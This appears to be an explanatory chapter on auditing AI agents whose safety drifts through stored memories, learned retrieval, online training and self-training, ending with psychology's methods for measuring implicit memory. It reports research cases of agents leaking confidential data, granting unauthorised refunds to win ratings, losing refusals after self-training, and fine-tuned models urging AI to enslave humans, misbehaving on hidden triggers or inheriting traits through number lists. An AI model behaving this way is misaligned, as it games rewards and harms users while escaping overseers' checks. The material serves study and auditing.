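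An agent's monthly error count can rise without any drift if the agent's tasks change. Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) show this in *Remembering More, Risking More*. They ran an email agent on a mailbox from Enron, the American energy company, covering the period before its collapse. Violations such as leaks of confidential information increased over time, but they also increased for an agent without memory, as the emails became more numerous and more sensitive.

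To isolate the effect of memory, the researchers saved read-only copies of the memory at regular points and asked the agent the same 40 questions with each copy. They counted an unsafe answer as a violation only if the agent answered the same question safely without memory and they could trace the unsafe content to something it had retrieved. In simulated office work, violation rates reached about 30% to 50% for memory designs that searched widely through old entries. A design that used only recent entries mostly stayed between 10% and 20%. The researchers chose questions likely to cause trouble, so these rates are much higher than an ordinary user would see. The results still show that risk can grow even when there is no attacker and every note in memory is true.

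Summaries added a further problem. In one example, two emails promised severance payments of £15,000 to one employee and £25,000 to another. The memory software combined them into a note about payments of £15,000 to £25,000 for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the agent promised £20,000. The note was a fair summary of the emails and became dangerous only when the agent used it to answer that question.

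An auditor may therefore learn more from reading notes together with the questions that retrieve them than from reading the notes alone. Al-Tawaha and colleagues built a monitor that does this automatically before the agent answers. It caught 97% of violations in a simulated medical practice and 98% in a simulated university office, though judging by its overall scores, around half of its alarms were false.

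### Deleting a note and its copies

Deleting a note such as "user dislikes warnings" works only if the deletion reaches every copy. In *Deployment-Time Memorization in Foundation-Model Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues planted made-up secret codes in users' conversations, let the memory software process the conversations, and then asked it to forget the codes. Deleting only the original text left copies in the summaries, and the researchers could still extract the codes from these in about 20% of cases.

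They could extract a code from the summaries about as often before any deletion, so deleting the original had no effect on the copies. In the other cases, the code had mostly never made it into a summary. Rewriting the summaries from cleaned text, deleting them, and replacing the code with a redaction mark each reduced the rate to zero. Developers can therefore fix the problem if they track which summaries came from which records.

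The deletion test covered only 50 conversations per setting and looked for exact copies of the codes. A preference is harder to trace because software can reword it. "User dislikes warnings" might survive as "keep replies short and direct", which a search for the original words wouldn't find. After deleting a note, an auditor should therefore search the store and also repeat the test that revealed the bad behaviour.

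### How a selection rule learns

So far, the software has mostly chosen memories by a fixed rule, such as similarity to the current task. With learned retrieval weighting, this rule changes too. *Memento* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that researches questions on the web and improves without any change to its language model. After each task, the agent stores a case consisting of the task, its plan and whether the plan succeeded. For a new task, it retrieves some old cases and shows them to the model, which writes a new plan.

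The agent's behaviour therefore depends on two things, the choice of case and the model's response to it. If s is the current task, M the store of cases and a a possible action, then

π(a | s, M) = Σ μ(c | s, M) × p(a | s, c),

where the sum runs over every case c in the store. Here μ is the probability of choosing case c, p is the probability that the fixed model takes action a after seeing c, and π is the overall probability of the action. Training changes only μ.

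In the simpler version of Memento, the software picks the cases whose tasks are most similar to the new one. In the trained version, a small neural network estimates Q, the probability that a particular case will help with a particular task, and the software picks the cases with the highest estimates. After the attempt, the reward r is 1 for success and 0 for failure, and training adjusts the network to reduce

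loss = −r log Q − (1 − r) log(1 − Q).

If the network estimates 0.6, the loss is 0.51 after a success and 0.92 after a failure. Reducing the loss raises the estimate after a success and lowers it after a failure. Because the same network scores every case for every task, one update can also change choices unrelated to the task that prompted it.

As with the cooking assistant's two entries about warnings, such training could cause drift while the notes stay the same. Invented figures show how large the effect might be. A customer-service agent has two stored cases. In one, it immediately refunded a regular customer for a broken lamp. In the other, it checked the order first and then gave the refund. Both refunds were correct. But suppose that after seeing the quick case, the model gives an unauthorised refund in 50% of difficult conversations, and after seeing the careful case it does so in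 5%. If the rule chooses the quick case 20% of the time, the overall rate is

0.2 × 50% + 0.8 × 5% = 14%.

Now suppose that the reward is the customer's rating, and that customers prefer fast refunds. Training might raise the share of the quick case to 90%, and the overall rate would become

0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 5% = 45.5%.

The agent now gives unauthorised refunds three times as often, although both cases are accurate records of good decisions. The auditor could discover the change by testing the agent, or from a log of which cases the software chose, if the developer kept one.

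It is still unknown whether this happens in practice. Zhou and colleagues rewarded correct answers to research questions, which is a much safer target than customer satisfaction. Stored cases improved accuracy by 4.7 to 9.6 percentage points on unfamiliar kinds of task, which gives developers a good reason to use such systems. But the researchers didn't measure how the training affects safety.

Adding new records can change which memories an agent uses, even if no trained rule chooses them and nobody edits the old ones. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) had an agent learn to put objects away in a simulated house, and then to clean objects before putting them away. It succeeded on 71% of the cleaning tasks, compared with 80.5% for an agent that had learned only the cleaning tasks. Both had detailed records of how to clean an object, but the first agent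 also had records that left out the cleaning step, and these competed for the same limited space in the context. When the agents stored general lessons instead of detailed records, the earlier experience helped.

### Successors to Memento

Several systems from 2026 train the choice of memories in other ways. In Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MemRL*, every memory carries its own usefulness score. Each time the agent uses the memory, the software updates the score by the rule

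new score = old score + α × (reward − old score),

where α sets the speed of learning. If α were 0.1, a memory with a score of 0.5 would move to 0.55 after a reward of 1 and to 0.45 after a reward of 0. To choose memories, the software first finds similar ones and then ranks them by a mixture of similarity and usefulness. An equal mixture worked best.

MemRL should be easier to audit than Memento's trained network, because an auditor can list the memories whose scores have risen most since the last audit. But the list doesn't show why the scores rose, and a high score doesn't mean that a memory describes good conduct. Around 12% of the memories in the highest band were records of failures, which the researchers attribute to useful lessons from near misses. Zhang and colleagues also acknowledge that when the agent uses several memories at once, it is hard to tell which of them helped. A bad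 example could gain a high score by being used alongside good ones.

*Memento-Skills* (2026), the Memento team's follow-up, stores reusable skills as files of instructions and code. A trained router picks the skill most likely to succeed. After a failure, a language model rewrites the skill it identifies as the cause, and the new version replaces the old one only if it passes an automatic test. An auditor can compare the two versions of the file line by line, but the router has no such readable history. *MemQ* (2026) also combines similarity with learned values.

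In *COUNTERMEM* (2026), the model drafts an action before seeing any memory, and a trained selector then either accepts the draft or gives the model one record and prompts it to revise. A developer who kept both the draft and the revision could see what each record had changed, although some differences could come from randomness in the model's answers. Keeping both versions would give an auditor valuable evidence and require little more than storage space.

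### Swapping stores and selection rules

When an agent with a trained selection rule becomes less safe, the cause may be the new memories, the new rule, or the two together. An auditor who has saved earlier copies of the memories and the rule can find out which by testing all four combinations of old and new. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used fixed questions and read-only memories, which are most of what this test requires. But their comparison of eight memory designs doesn't separate the causes, because the designs differ both in what they store and in how they select memories.

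Suppose the refund agent has worked from March to September. The auditor gives each combination 400 difficult refund requests and records how often the agent issues an unauthorised refund. The figures are invented.

| | March selection rule | September selection rule |
|---|---|---|
| March store | 4% | 6% |
| September store | 7% | 19% |

The rate has risen by 15 percentage points, from 4% to 19%. With the March rule, the new memories add 3 points (7 − 4). With the March store, the new rule adds 2 points (6 − 4). Together these account for only 5 points, so the remaining 10 come from the interaction between them:

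19 − 7 − 6 + 4 = 10.

A likely explanation is that the agent stored many quick refunds over the summer while the rule learned to favour them. The March rule rarely picks the new cases, and the March store has few quick refunds for the September rule to pick.

An auditor who skipped one of the combinations could easily blame the wrong part. Changing the store first and then the rule would seem to show that the memories caused 3 points of the rise and the rule 12. The opposite order would assign 2 points to the rule and 13 to the memories. Both calculations are correct, but neither shows that most of the harm requires both changes.

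The interaction is also harder to measure than the overall rise, because it combines the random error from all four tests. If the answers are independent, 400 requests per combination give a margin of error of about 5.5 points either way, so the interaction is probably real. With 40 requests per combination, the margin would be about 17 points, and the same result could be due to chance.

The swap is harder in some systems. Memento's network can score any case, but the March version never trained on the summer's cases and may score them badly. MemRL attaches a score to each memory, so new memories have no March score, and the auditor would have to give them the system's starting value for new entries. The auditor should also test the model with no memories. If it still gives unauthorised refunds 4% of the time, the March memories weren't raising the rate.

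Once the auditor has found an interaction, they can go back to the readable store, list the cases that the September rule chose before each unauthorised refund, remove them one at a time and repeat the test. Meanwhile, the developer can restore the March rule, which in this example cuts the rate from 19% to 7% without discarding any memories. But if customer ratings remain the reward, further training will probably push the rule back towards quick refunds.

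## Experiments on agents whose weights change with use

If the refund agent had learned by changing its weights, the auditor would have had no stored cases to list or remove. Researchers have built agents and models that learn this way and measured how their behaviour changed. Many became less safe, sometimes after training on data that contained nothing dangerous.

### How a user's reply becomes a weight update

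*OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that trains an agent while people use it. The agent runs in OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and its model is hosted on a server. The system treats whatever follows each of the agent's actions, such as the user's next message or the output of a program the agent ran, as evidence about that action. A second model, the judge, reads the action and what followed, then scores the action +1, 0 or −1. If the user has to ask the same thing again, the score will probably be −1.

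A score of −1 means the reply was bad, but doesn't indicate how to improve it. So when the user's message contains a correction, such as "you should have checked the file first", the judge also turns it into a short hint. The system adds the hint to the original request and calculates how likely the agent's model would have been to write each word if it had seen the hint. Training then moves the model's behaviour without the hint towards those probabilities.

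Suppose the agent starts a line in bold with a probability of 0.6, and a hint to write plainly would lower this to 0.05. The system takes the natural logarithm of 0.05/0.6, which is about −2.5, and raises it to −1 to limit how much a single hint can change the model. It then multiplies this by roughly the original probability, which gives −0.6. For a plain word whose probability would rise from 0.3 to 0.7, the same calculation gives about +0.25. Training therefore makes the bold text less likely and the plain word more likely.

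The scores and the hints feed a single update, which reduces

total loss = w₁ × (loss from the score) + w₂ × (loss from the hint).

Wang and colleagues set both w₁ and w₂ to 1. Almost every reply gets a score, while hints are rarer but carry much more information. In the tests with personal agents, the system updated the model's weights after every 16 samples.

The hint is the closest thing this agent has to a note, because it states in words what the user seemed to want. But the agent only trains on the hint and doesn't consult it later. If a developer saved every hint, an auditor would have a useful list of intended lessons, though not a record of how widely the model had applied them.

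### Learning faster than an agent with notes

To test the system, Wang and colleagues had a larger language model play three people who use the agent for schoolwork: a student doing maths homework, a teaching assistant who wants it graded in detail, and a teacher who wants friendly comments. The user's first message in a session never mentions these preferences, so the agent can satisfy them straight away only if it has learned them. The researchers counted how many sessions it took for the agent's first reply to meet the user's preference three times in a row.

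| Method | Average sessions, one model shared by all three users | Average sessions, a separate model for each user |
|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw-RL (scores and hints) | 10.3 | 15.0 |
| Scores only | 14.1 | 21.1 |
| Hints only | 29.7 | 29.4 |
| Mem0 (stored memories) | 14.5 | 15.1 |
| Cognee (stored memories) | 14.9 | 15.1 |

The figure of 10.3 sessions applies only when the three users share a model. With separate models, OpenClaw-RL was no faster on average than the memory tools, and it was slower for the student, taking 19.2 sessions compared with 13.4 for Mem0. Wang and colleagues suspect that the three preferences are related, so learning one helps with the others. If so, the system was fast because one user's feedback changed the replies that the others got.

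The simulated student wants to use AI for homework without appearing to, and asks for a revision whenever a reply contains signs of AI writing, such as bold text, numbered lists or a boxed final answer. The LessWrong post cited this homework experiment as an example of a job rewarding bad behaviour. The training directly rewards plain formatting, which is harmless in itself. But the student wants plain formatting in order to mislead a teacher, and that purpose is part of the model's input if the student mentions it. The model might learn only to avoid bold text, or it might also become more willing to help people hide things. The number of sessions doesn't show which of these happened, so an auditor would have to test the agent on other kinds of concealment, such as disguising a false expense claim.

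Each simulated user also had one fixed preference, which made them easier to learn from than most people. Wang and colleagues warn that real users may give misleading or malicious corrections, and that a personal model may encode private information.

### Self-training on harmless problems

An agent can also train itself without any users. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested several models that had done this in *Your Agent May Misevolve*. The Shanghai AI Laboratory later reused the method of this "misevolution" study for its tests of stored episodes. The study covers changes to an agent's weights, memory, tools and workflow, so it allows a rough comparison between implicit adaptation and an explicit memory store.

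In one form of self-training, called Absolute-Zero, a model invents coding problems and then tries to solve them. A computer runs the code to check the answers. The model gets a reward for correct solutions and for inventing problems that it can learn from. The training uses no outside data, and nobody gives the model harmful examples.

Shao and colleagues compared four Absolute-Zero models with the models they had started from. On HarmBench, a set of 400 harmful requests, the share of safe answers fell by between 4.5 and 7.8 percentage points. A fall of 4.5 points is 18 answers, so chance could explain it in a single model. But all four models also became less safe on two other sets of requests, one of which has more than 21,000 requests, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. The two models designed for coding changed most on requests for malicious software. After self-training, the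 share of these requests they refused fell from 31.3% to 0.6% in one model and from 32.5% to 5.0% in the other.

Meanwhile, the models got better at their tasks. The smaller coding model's score on a set of maths problems rose from 54.0% to 72.6%, so a developer who tracked only performance would have seen steady improvement.

The models in the previous experiment weren't very safe to begin with, giving unsafe answers to about a third of the HarmBench requests. In *Safe Evolution with Circuit Anchors*, Liu, Fu and Ho (2026) trained three small models that had already learned to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They used Absolute-Zero and a second method that improves mathematical reasoning. The models refused 96% to 99% of 520 harmful requests at the start and about 70% to 75% after 500 training steps, with most of the decline in the first 200 steps. Good safety training at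 the start therefore didn't prevent the decline, at least in models of this size.

Shao and colleagues also tested SEAgent, which operates a computer through its screen and sets itself harder tasks as it improves. It completed unsafe actions in 39.5% of test cases before self-training and 55.3% afterwards. In one case, a user wanted to put a horrific picture into an ordinary video to frighten people on social media. The agent refused before self-training but started the task afterwards. Part of the rise may reflect greater skill, because an agent that is better at using software will also succeed at harmful tasks more often. But the researchers also measured how often another model judged that the agent intended to do something unsafe, and that rose in most categories too.

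### Why harmless data might make a model less safe

Shao and colleagues examined the problems and solutions that one Absolute-Zero model had generated and found only ordinary coding tasks. They then used supervised fine-tuning to train the original model on the correctly solved problems from this set. The original model had given safe answers to 70.5% of the HarmBench requests. The figure was 63.5% after reward-based self-training and 52.25% after supervised fine-tuning.

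Neither harmful examples nor reward-based training was necessary for the decline. The researchers suggest that the main cause may be the pressure to improve at a task, which can overwrite safety training that affects the model only superficially. Their experiment fits this explanation but can't confirm it, because both versions involved this pressure and they tried this on only one model.

Harmless training doesn't always weaken safety. *CSULoRA* (Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which it did, but in the paper's own trials the effect depended on the dataset and training settings. Bakman and colleagues' normal Llama model also barely changed after 32 ordinary examples. The amount of training probably matters, as does how closely the task resembles the dangerous requests. Shao and colleagues' coding models, for example, wrote more malicious code after being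 trained to write code. An auditor can't assume that harmless training data made an agent less safe, but should treat it as a possibility.

### Weights and memory side by side

In Shao and colleagues' main memory experiment, a large coding model worked on software-repair tasks for three rounds and stored the strategies it drew from them, while its weights stayed fixed. The table compares this experiment with the self-training experiments.

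| | Self-training | Stored strategies |
|---|---|---|
| What changed | The model's weights | Text added to the model's context |
| Source of the lessons | Coding problems that the model invented | Software-repair tasks |
| Refusals of requests for malicious code | Fell from 31.3% to 0.6% (smaller coding model) | Fell from 99.4% to 54.4% |
| Attempted repair | More training, on 1,000 pairs of examples about safety | An instruction to treat memories as references, not rules |
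| Result of the repair | Safe answers on HarmBench, which had fallen from 64.0% to 59.5%, rose to 62.75% (smaller general model) | Refusals rose to 66.9% |

These figures don't show which kind of learning is more dangerous, because the models differ greatly in size and in how safe they were originally. Neither repair fully worked. The extra training recovered about 70% of what the model had lost, and the instruction about a quarter. The extra training also needed outside data and human supervision, which self-training is supposed to avoid.

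Shao and colleagues also followed some agents over time. They tested the self-trained models every ten steps and saw safety decline gradually. A customer-service agent with stored memories behaved well for about 60 rounds of conversation and then became much less safe. The change can be traced in the logs to an unreasonable refund it granted between rounds 50 and 60. The refund earned a high rating, and the agent then began to treat refunds as the way to get good ratings. The researchers used only ten test questions at each check, so the change may look more sudden than it was.

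Auditors don't seem able to tell from the shape of a decline whether weights or memories caused it. The agents in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* learned through stored experience, yet they kept becoming less safe in runs of more than 800 steps. The logs are more useful for telling the two apart. Shao and colleagues could identify the refund that had changed the customer-service agent. They also had the problems that the Absolute-Zero model had trained on, but found none that would explain its decline.

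### Narrow training with broad effects

When training data contain something harmful, the effects can spread far beyond the subject of the data. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) call this emergent misalignment in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which a user asks for help and the reply contains a security flaw, with no warning or explanation. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new tasks.

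The model's answers to questions unrelated to code also changed. When asked for its philosophical thoughts about AI, it answered that AI should enslave humans. When a user said she was fed up with her husband, it suggested hiring a hitman. On a set of such questions selected by the researchers, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. The rate was about 50% when the experiment used the newer GPT-4.1, and weaker models hardly showed the effect.

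Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find the cause. They trained a model on secure code in the same way, and it didn't become misaligned. Neither did a model trained to stop refusing harmful requests. A third model, trained on the same insecure code but with users who explicitly asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security, didn't become broadly misaligned either. The researchers conclude that the apparent intention behind the code matters, as well as the code itself. A model that learns to put flaws into an unsuspecting user's program seems to learn something more general about how to treat people.

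The model trained to stop refusing complied with harmful requests but gave few misaligned answers to ordinary questions. The model trained on insecure code gave more misaligned answers to ordinary questions, yet usually kept refusing explicitly harmful requests. This difference is especially important for auditors because a test made up only of harmful requests, like most of the tests in the self-training experiments, would have largely missed the change in the insecure-code model.

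The wording of a question also affects the result. In another experiment, Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o to continue lists of numbers. The lists came from a model instructed to be evil, and often included numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the instructions weren't in the training data. The trained model gave the most misaligned answers when asked to reply in a format close to the number lists, and fewer when asked the same questions normally. Similarly, some models that had seemed fine gave misaligned answers when asked to reply in Python code. The researchers also built a model that misbehaved only when the user's message contained a particular trigger. An auditor should therefore ask some questions in the style of the work the agent has been doing.

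*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) confirms that the effect varies a lot between questions. An average over a fixed set of questions may therefore depend as much on the choice of questions as on the model.

### Can a model learn the narrow lesson alone?

Betley and colleagues tested an open model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, every ten training steps to see whether training could be stopped after the model had learned its task but before it became misaligned. Models trained on secure and insecure code began to differ in their coding before step 40, and in their broader behaviour at about step 40. Both differences then kept growing, so stopping early would also have limited how well the model learned the task.

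*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* gives a possible reason why training on a narrow harmful task can make a model misbehave more broadly. A model can learn harmful behaviour in one area only, but ordinary training tends to produce the broad version because it is more stable and makes more efficient use of changes to the model. Zhang and colleagues tried several training schedules, and none taught the narrow task equally well while leaving the model clearly better behaved elsewhere.

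*Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* describes a survey in which experts recorded their predictions in advance and failed to predict this result. Someone who had inspected the insecure code before training would probably have noticed the security flaws and expected the model to write insecure code, but would not have expected it to bring up hitmen.

However, all 6,000 of Betley and colleagues' examples contained a flaw, and no ordinary group of users would supply data like that. Shao and colleagues likewise distinguish misevolution, which arises without deliberately harmful data, from emergent misalignment. Still, the two may be closer than they seem. Betley and colleagues cite other researchers who produced emergent misalignment with bad medical advice, and others who produced it by training models that cheat on their tasks for a higher reward. An agent that learns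 from its users' ratings could learn to cheat this way by itself, as the customer-service agent did with refunds.

### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Unlike emergent misalignment, subliminal learning may leave nothing wrong in the training data for an auditor to find. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the original experiment, by Cloud and colleagues in 2025. The researchers give a teacher model an instruction such as "You are obsessed with cats" and then have it continue lists of numbers, for example "845, 778, 982". They train a student model on the lists alone, which never mention cats. The student sometimes picks up the obsession anyway. It may name the cat as its favourite animal, or even answer "Purrfect!" to other questions.

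Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also in a small open model from the Qwen family. Other researchers then found it in a small Gemma model. The method is not restricted to harmless traits such as a love of cats. Betley and colleagues' number lists show that a broadly malicious attitude can also pass through numbers, although an attentive reader could have taken some warning from the 666 and 911 in those lists.

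Only some student models acquire the trait, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to training with LoRA adapters. Its evidence comes from open models, because OpenAI doesn't disclose how it fine-tunes the models it offers to customers. If this explanation is right, developers who retrain a model's full weights have less reason to worry about the effect than developers who give each user an adapter.

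### Why reading the training data isn't enough

An auditor could learn more from reading the training data in some of these experiments than in others. The insecure code has visible flaws, but they don't show how broadly training on it will change the model's behaviour. The Absolute-Zero problems apparently contain nothing harmful, yet the models became less safe. The number lists in the cat experiment carry the trait in some form that a person can't see. An auditor checking only for visible problems would therefore have approved the data in the last two experiments.

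Even visible flaws in the training data may not determine whether a model becomes misaligned. Betley and colleagues found that training a model on insecure code made it broadly misaligned when the users in the training examples hadn't asked for insecure code, but not when they had. Someone who read only the code couldn't have told the two datasets apart.

Several of the experiments also share a step that is missing from ordinary training data. A model receives an instruction and produces text or probabilities, and training then teaches a model to behave that way without the instruction. In the number experiments, the instruction was to be evil or to love cats. In OpenClaw-RL, it is the hint that the judge drew from the user's correction. A developer who keeps the training examples but discards the instructions loses what may be the most informative part of the record. The instructions take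 very little space to store, and in both number experiments a developer could have used them to identify the source of the trait immediately.

For data with no such instructions, an auditor could repeat the training instead of reading the data. The auditor would train one copy of the reference version on the data and another on similar data that nobody suspects, then ask both the same questions. Betley and colleagues did essentially this when they compared models trained on secure and insecure code. If only the first copy changes, the auditor has good evidence that the data caused the drift, even if nobody can tell which examples were responsible. The method takes a lot of computation, and it still depends on asking the right questions.

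### Adapters for individual users

Sui and colleagues found that private adapters trained separately for different users have a lot in common, so an auditor might not need a separate investigation for every user. They identified 32 directions of change, less than 1% of the number available, in the adapters of one group of users, then measured how much of the change in other users' adapters ran along the same directions. These directions accounted for between 54% and 68% of the change, measured by its squared size, compared with 0.78% for 32 random directions.

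Some of this overlap had little to do with individual users. Directions from random groupings of the same size also captured a substantial share, though directions from real users captured 14 to 21 percentage points more. Much of a "personal" adapter therefore seems to consist of changes that many people's adapters share. An auditor might be able to study these common directions once for all users. The overlap also suggests that a harmful change could appear in many private adapters at once, without any data passing between users.

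The effect of these directions also depended heavily on the question. Sui and colleagues calculated how strengthening each of eight shared directions would affect the model's errors. On two classification tasks, differences between questions from the same user accounted for 83% and 61% of the variation in these effects. An adapter that has no effect on one question may have a large effect on another, so a handful of questions is a poor test of what it does. The study's 12 performance measures cover accuracy and wording, not safety.

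Marchenko Breneur and colleagues measured safety by testing models on 520 harmful requests, with and without adapters trained on 20,000 examples. Of those examples, 19,000 taught a model to follow detailed instructions and 1,000 were unsafe. The original Llama model, with about three billion parameters, failed to refuse 14 of the requests, or 2.7%. With the adapter, it failed to refuse 315, or 60.6%. For a Gemma model of similar size, the failure rate rose from 2.5% to 48.9%. The adapters also made both models clearly better at following instructions, so the same training again produced both useful and harmful changes.

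Their repair method, CSULoRA, tries to separate the two without retraining. It compares the safety-trained model with an earlier version from before that training, and treats the main directions of difference as the ones related to safety. It then divides the adapter's change to each matrix into four parts, according to whether the patterns it responds to and the patterns it produces lie along those directions. The part that fits on both sides stays as it is. The method multiplies each of the other parts by

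1 / (1 + E / E₀),

where E is the squared size of that part. E₀ is the squared size of the part that stays, plus 5% of the total for all four.

Suppose the part that fits on both sides has a squared size of 40, the two parts that fit on only one side have 10 each, and the part that fits on neither has 40. Then E₀ is 40 + 5 = 45. The method shrinks the part that fits on neither side to 53% of its original strength and the two that fit on only one side to 82%. Large changes that have little to do with the safety directions therefore shrink most, but none disappears.

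After this treatment, the Llama model failed to refuse only 9 of the 520 requests, slightly fewer than before it had an adapter. It kept about 60% of its improvement in following instructions. The Gemma model's failure rate fell to 1.4%, and its instruction-following score rose slightly. This is a much fuller recovery than Shao and colleagues achieved with extra training, perhaps because an adapter keeps the new learning separate from the original weights.

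But the method may not work as well on other models. An older repair method, SafeLoRA, reduced the Gemma model's failures to 4.0% but left the Llama model's at 62.1%. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues counted a refusal only if it contained one of a list of common phrases, and they trained each model with a single random seed. More importantly, they measured safety only through harmful requests. Betley and colleagues' insecure-code models would often have passed such a test while giving dangerous advice when asked ordinary questions, so a low failure rate doesn't prove that a repair has removed every harmful change.

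None of these studies followed real users' adapters over time. Sui and colleagues trained each adapter on a fixed history from a benchmark, and Marchenko Breneur and colleagues mixed in the unsafe examples themselves. *Securing LLMs in the Wild* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) names continuous training on people's own devices as a source of drift in safety behaviour, but its experiments compare compressed models and don't track adapters in use. A real user's history might contain no unsafe examples, or a few scattered over a year among thousands of ordinary requests. The developer of the cooking assistant can't work out from these results how many complaints about raw egg would make a user's adapter also drop the warning about bleach.

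## How psychologists measure memory that people cannot report

In the experiments on retrained models, researchers inferred what a model had learned by observing its later behaviour. Since the nineteenth century, psychologists have done the same with people who, like Claparède's patient, can't report what they learned. They have to show that performance changed, that the earlier experience caused the change, and that the person wasn't consciously remembering it. The last has proved the hardest to show, and researchers still disagree about how well their methods do this.

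### Savings

Hermann Ebbinghaus, a German psychologist, published the first such measure in 1885. He memorised lists of meaningless syllables, let some time pass, and learned the same lists again. Relearning usually took less effort, even when he could no longer recite the list. Savings is the share of the original effort that he avoided the second time:

savings = (first effort − second effort) / first effort.

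Suppose a list of syllables takes 20 readings to learn in March and 12 to relearn in April. The savings are (20 − 12)/20 = 40%. Some memory of the list seems to have survived, even if the learner could not recall a single syllable before starting again.

Practice could also explain the savings, because people who memorise a lot of lists get better at it. A fair test therefore includes a new list of the same difficulty, also learned in April. If the new list takes 15 readings, practice explains five of the eight readings saved, and only the other three are evidence of remembering the old list. Compared with the new list, the savings are (15 − 12)/15, or 20%.

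### Priming

The savings method compares two rounds of learning, but later researchers developed quicker tests that work with single words or pictures. In word-stem completion, people read a list that includes, say, "reason". They later see "rea___" and complete it with the first word that comes to mind. "Reach" and "react" would also fit, but people who have read "reason" choose it more often than people who have not. In word-fragment completion, people fill in letters missing from the middle of a word, such as "c_ke". In perceptual identification, they name a word or picture that is hard to see.

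The instructions for indirect tests like these don't mention the earlier list, unlike those for direct tests such as recall and recognition (Reingold and Goshen-Gottstein, 1996, *Separating Consciously Controlled and Automatic Influences in Memory for New Associations*). ImplicitMemBench, a set of tests for language models, also uses the indirect approach.

The advantage that earlier exposure gives is called priming. For stem completion,

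priming = (share of stems completed with studied words) − (share completed with the same words by people who hadn't studied them).

If people complete 45% of word stems with the studied words, and would have completed 15% that way without studying them, priming is 30 percentage points. Researchers have to subtract the 15% because some words come to mind easily anyway. Reingold and Goshen-Gottstein rotated their words so that some participants studied each one and others didn't. An unusually easy word then raised both percentages equally, so its easiness couldn't be mistaken for memory.

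### Amnesia and false fame

The best-known evidence that priming can survive without recall comes from people with amnesia, who have great difficulty consciously remembering recent events. In a 1984 experiment, Graf, Squire and Mandler gave the same kinds of test to people with and without amnesia (described in McCabe, Roediger and Karpicke, 2010, *Automatic processing influences free recall*).

| Test | People without amnesia | People with amnesia |
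|---|---|---|
| Recall the studied words without help | 37% | 14% |
| Use word stems to recall the studied words | 69% | 58% |
| Complete word stems with the first word that comes to mind | 49% | 57% |

The two stem tests differ only in their instructions. People without amnesia did 20 points better when the instructions told them to think back to the list, while patients with amnesia did only one point better. The patients apparently couldn't search their memories deliberately, but the studied words came to mind for them at least as often as for people without amnesia.

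When two tests of the same learning give different results, as they do here, psychologists call it a dissociation. To show that the patients retained something, it is enough that they completed more stems with studied words than they would have by chance. Showing that their priming was completely normal takes more evidence, because it means showing that no difference exists, and a small or imprecise experiment can easily miss one.

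Similar dissociations occur in people with healthy memories. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had people read a list of names and later judge which names belonged to famous people. Reading an unknown name made it feel familiar later, and people sometimes mistook the familiarity for fame. Doing a second task while reading made them much worse at recognising the names later, but they were just as likely to make this mistake. People who made it couldn't report where the familiarity came from, and they also had a wrong explanation for it.

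### Separating recollection from automatic influence

People may still remember deliberately during an indirect test. Someone completing "rea___" may notice that the answers keep coming from the earlier list and start trying to recall it. Yonelinas and Jacoby (1996), in *Response Bias and the Process-Dissociation Procedure*, point out that a word can also come to mind automatically during a direct test. McCabe and colleagues suspect that this is how the amnesic patients recalled 14% of the words.

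In 1991, Larry Jacoby proposed the process-dissociation procedure, which avoids the need for a test that measures only automatic memory. It uses two versions of the same test, one in which automatic memory and conscious recollection lead to the same answer and one in which they lead to different answers.

Suppose people study a list of words that includes "motel" and later see the stem "mot__", which could also be completed as "motor". In the inclusion test, they try to complete the stem with a studied word, and if they can't recall one, they write the first word that comes to mind. In the exclusion test, they must complete it with a word that wasn't on the list. Let R be the probability that they consciously recollect "motel", and A the probability that it comes to mind automatically.

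In the inclusion test, people write "motel" if they recollect it. They also write it if they don't recollect it but it comes to mind anyway. If A is the same whether or not recollection succeeds,

inclusion = R + A(1 − R).

In the exclusion test, people who recollect "motel" know to avoid it. They write it only when it comes to mind and they don't recollect seeing it, so

exclusion = A(1 − R).

Subtracting the second equation from the first leaves R, and dividing the exclusion rate by 1 − R gives A:

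R = inclusion − exclusion

A = exclusion / (1 − R).

Jacoby, Toth and Yonelinas used the procedure to study attention in *Separating Conscious and Unconscious Influences of Memory* (1993). Half the participants gave the words their full attention, while the other half did another task at the same time. According to Garcia-Marques and Ferreira's *Paradigma de suporte ao procedimento de dissociação de processos* (2012), participants had to complete green stems with studied words and red stems with new ones. The table shows the resulting estimates of R and A and the approximate test results they imply.

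| | Full attention | Divided attention |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion: stems completed with studied words | 0.60 | 0.46 |
| Exclusion: stems completed with studied words | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| R, conscious recollection | 0.25 | 0.00 |
| A, automatic influence | 0.47 | 0.46 |

With full attention, R = 0.60 − 0.35 = 0.25, and A = 0.35/0.75 = 0.47. With divided attention, people used studied words just as often when trying to avoid them as when trying to use them. R is therefore zero, meaning they had no conscious control over whether the list affected their answers, but the words still came to mind about as often as with full attention.

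Some of those words would have come to mind even if people hadn't studied them. To find how much of A is due to memory, researchers subtract the rate at which people produce the same words when they haven't seen them.

McCabe and colleagues applied the same logic to recall without word stems as cues. They had 48 students listen to lists of animals, sports, clothes and parts of the body. Half the students also watched a stream of digits and pressed a key whenever three odd digits appeared in a row. The students then wrote down 20 members of each category, either including the words they had heard or avoiding them. Dividing attention again reduced the estimate of conscious recollection (R) but not the estimate of automatic influence (A), which suggests that even free recall, often treated as a pure measure of conscious memory, is partly automatic.

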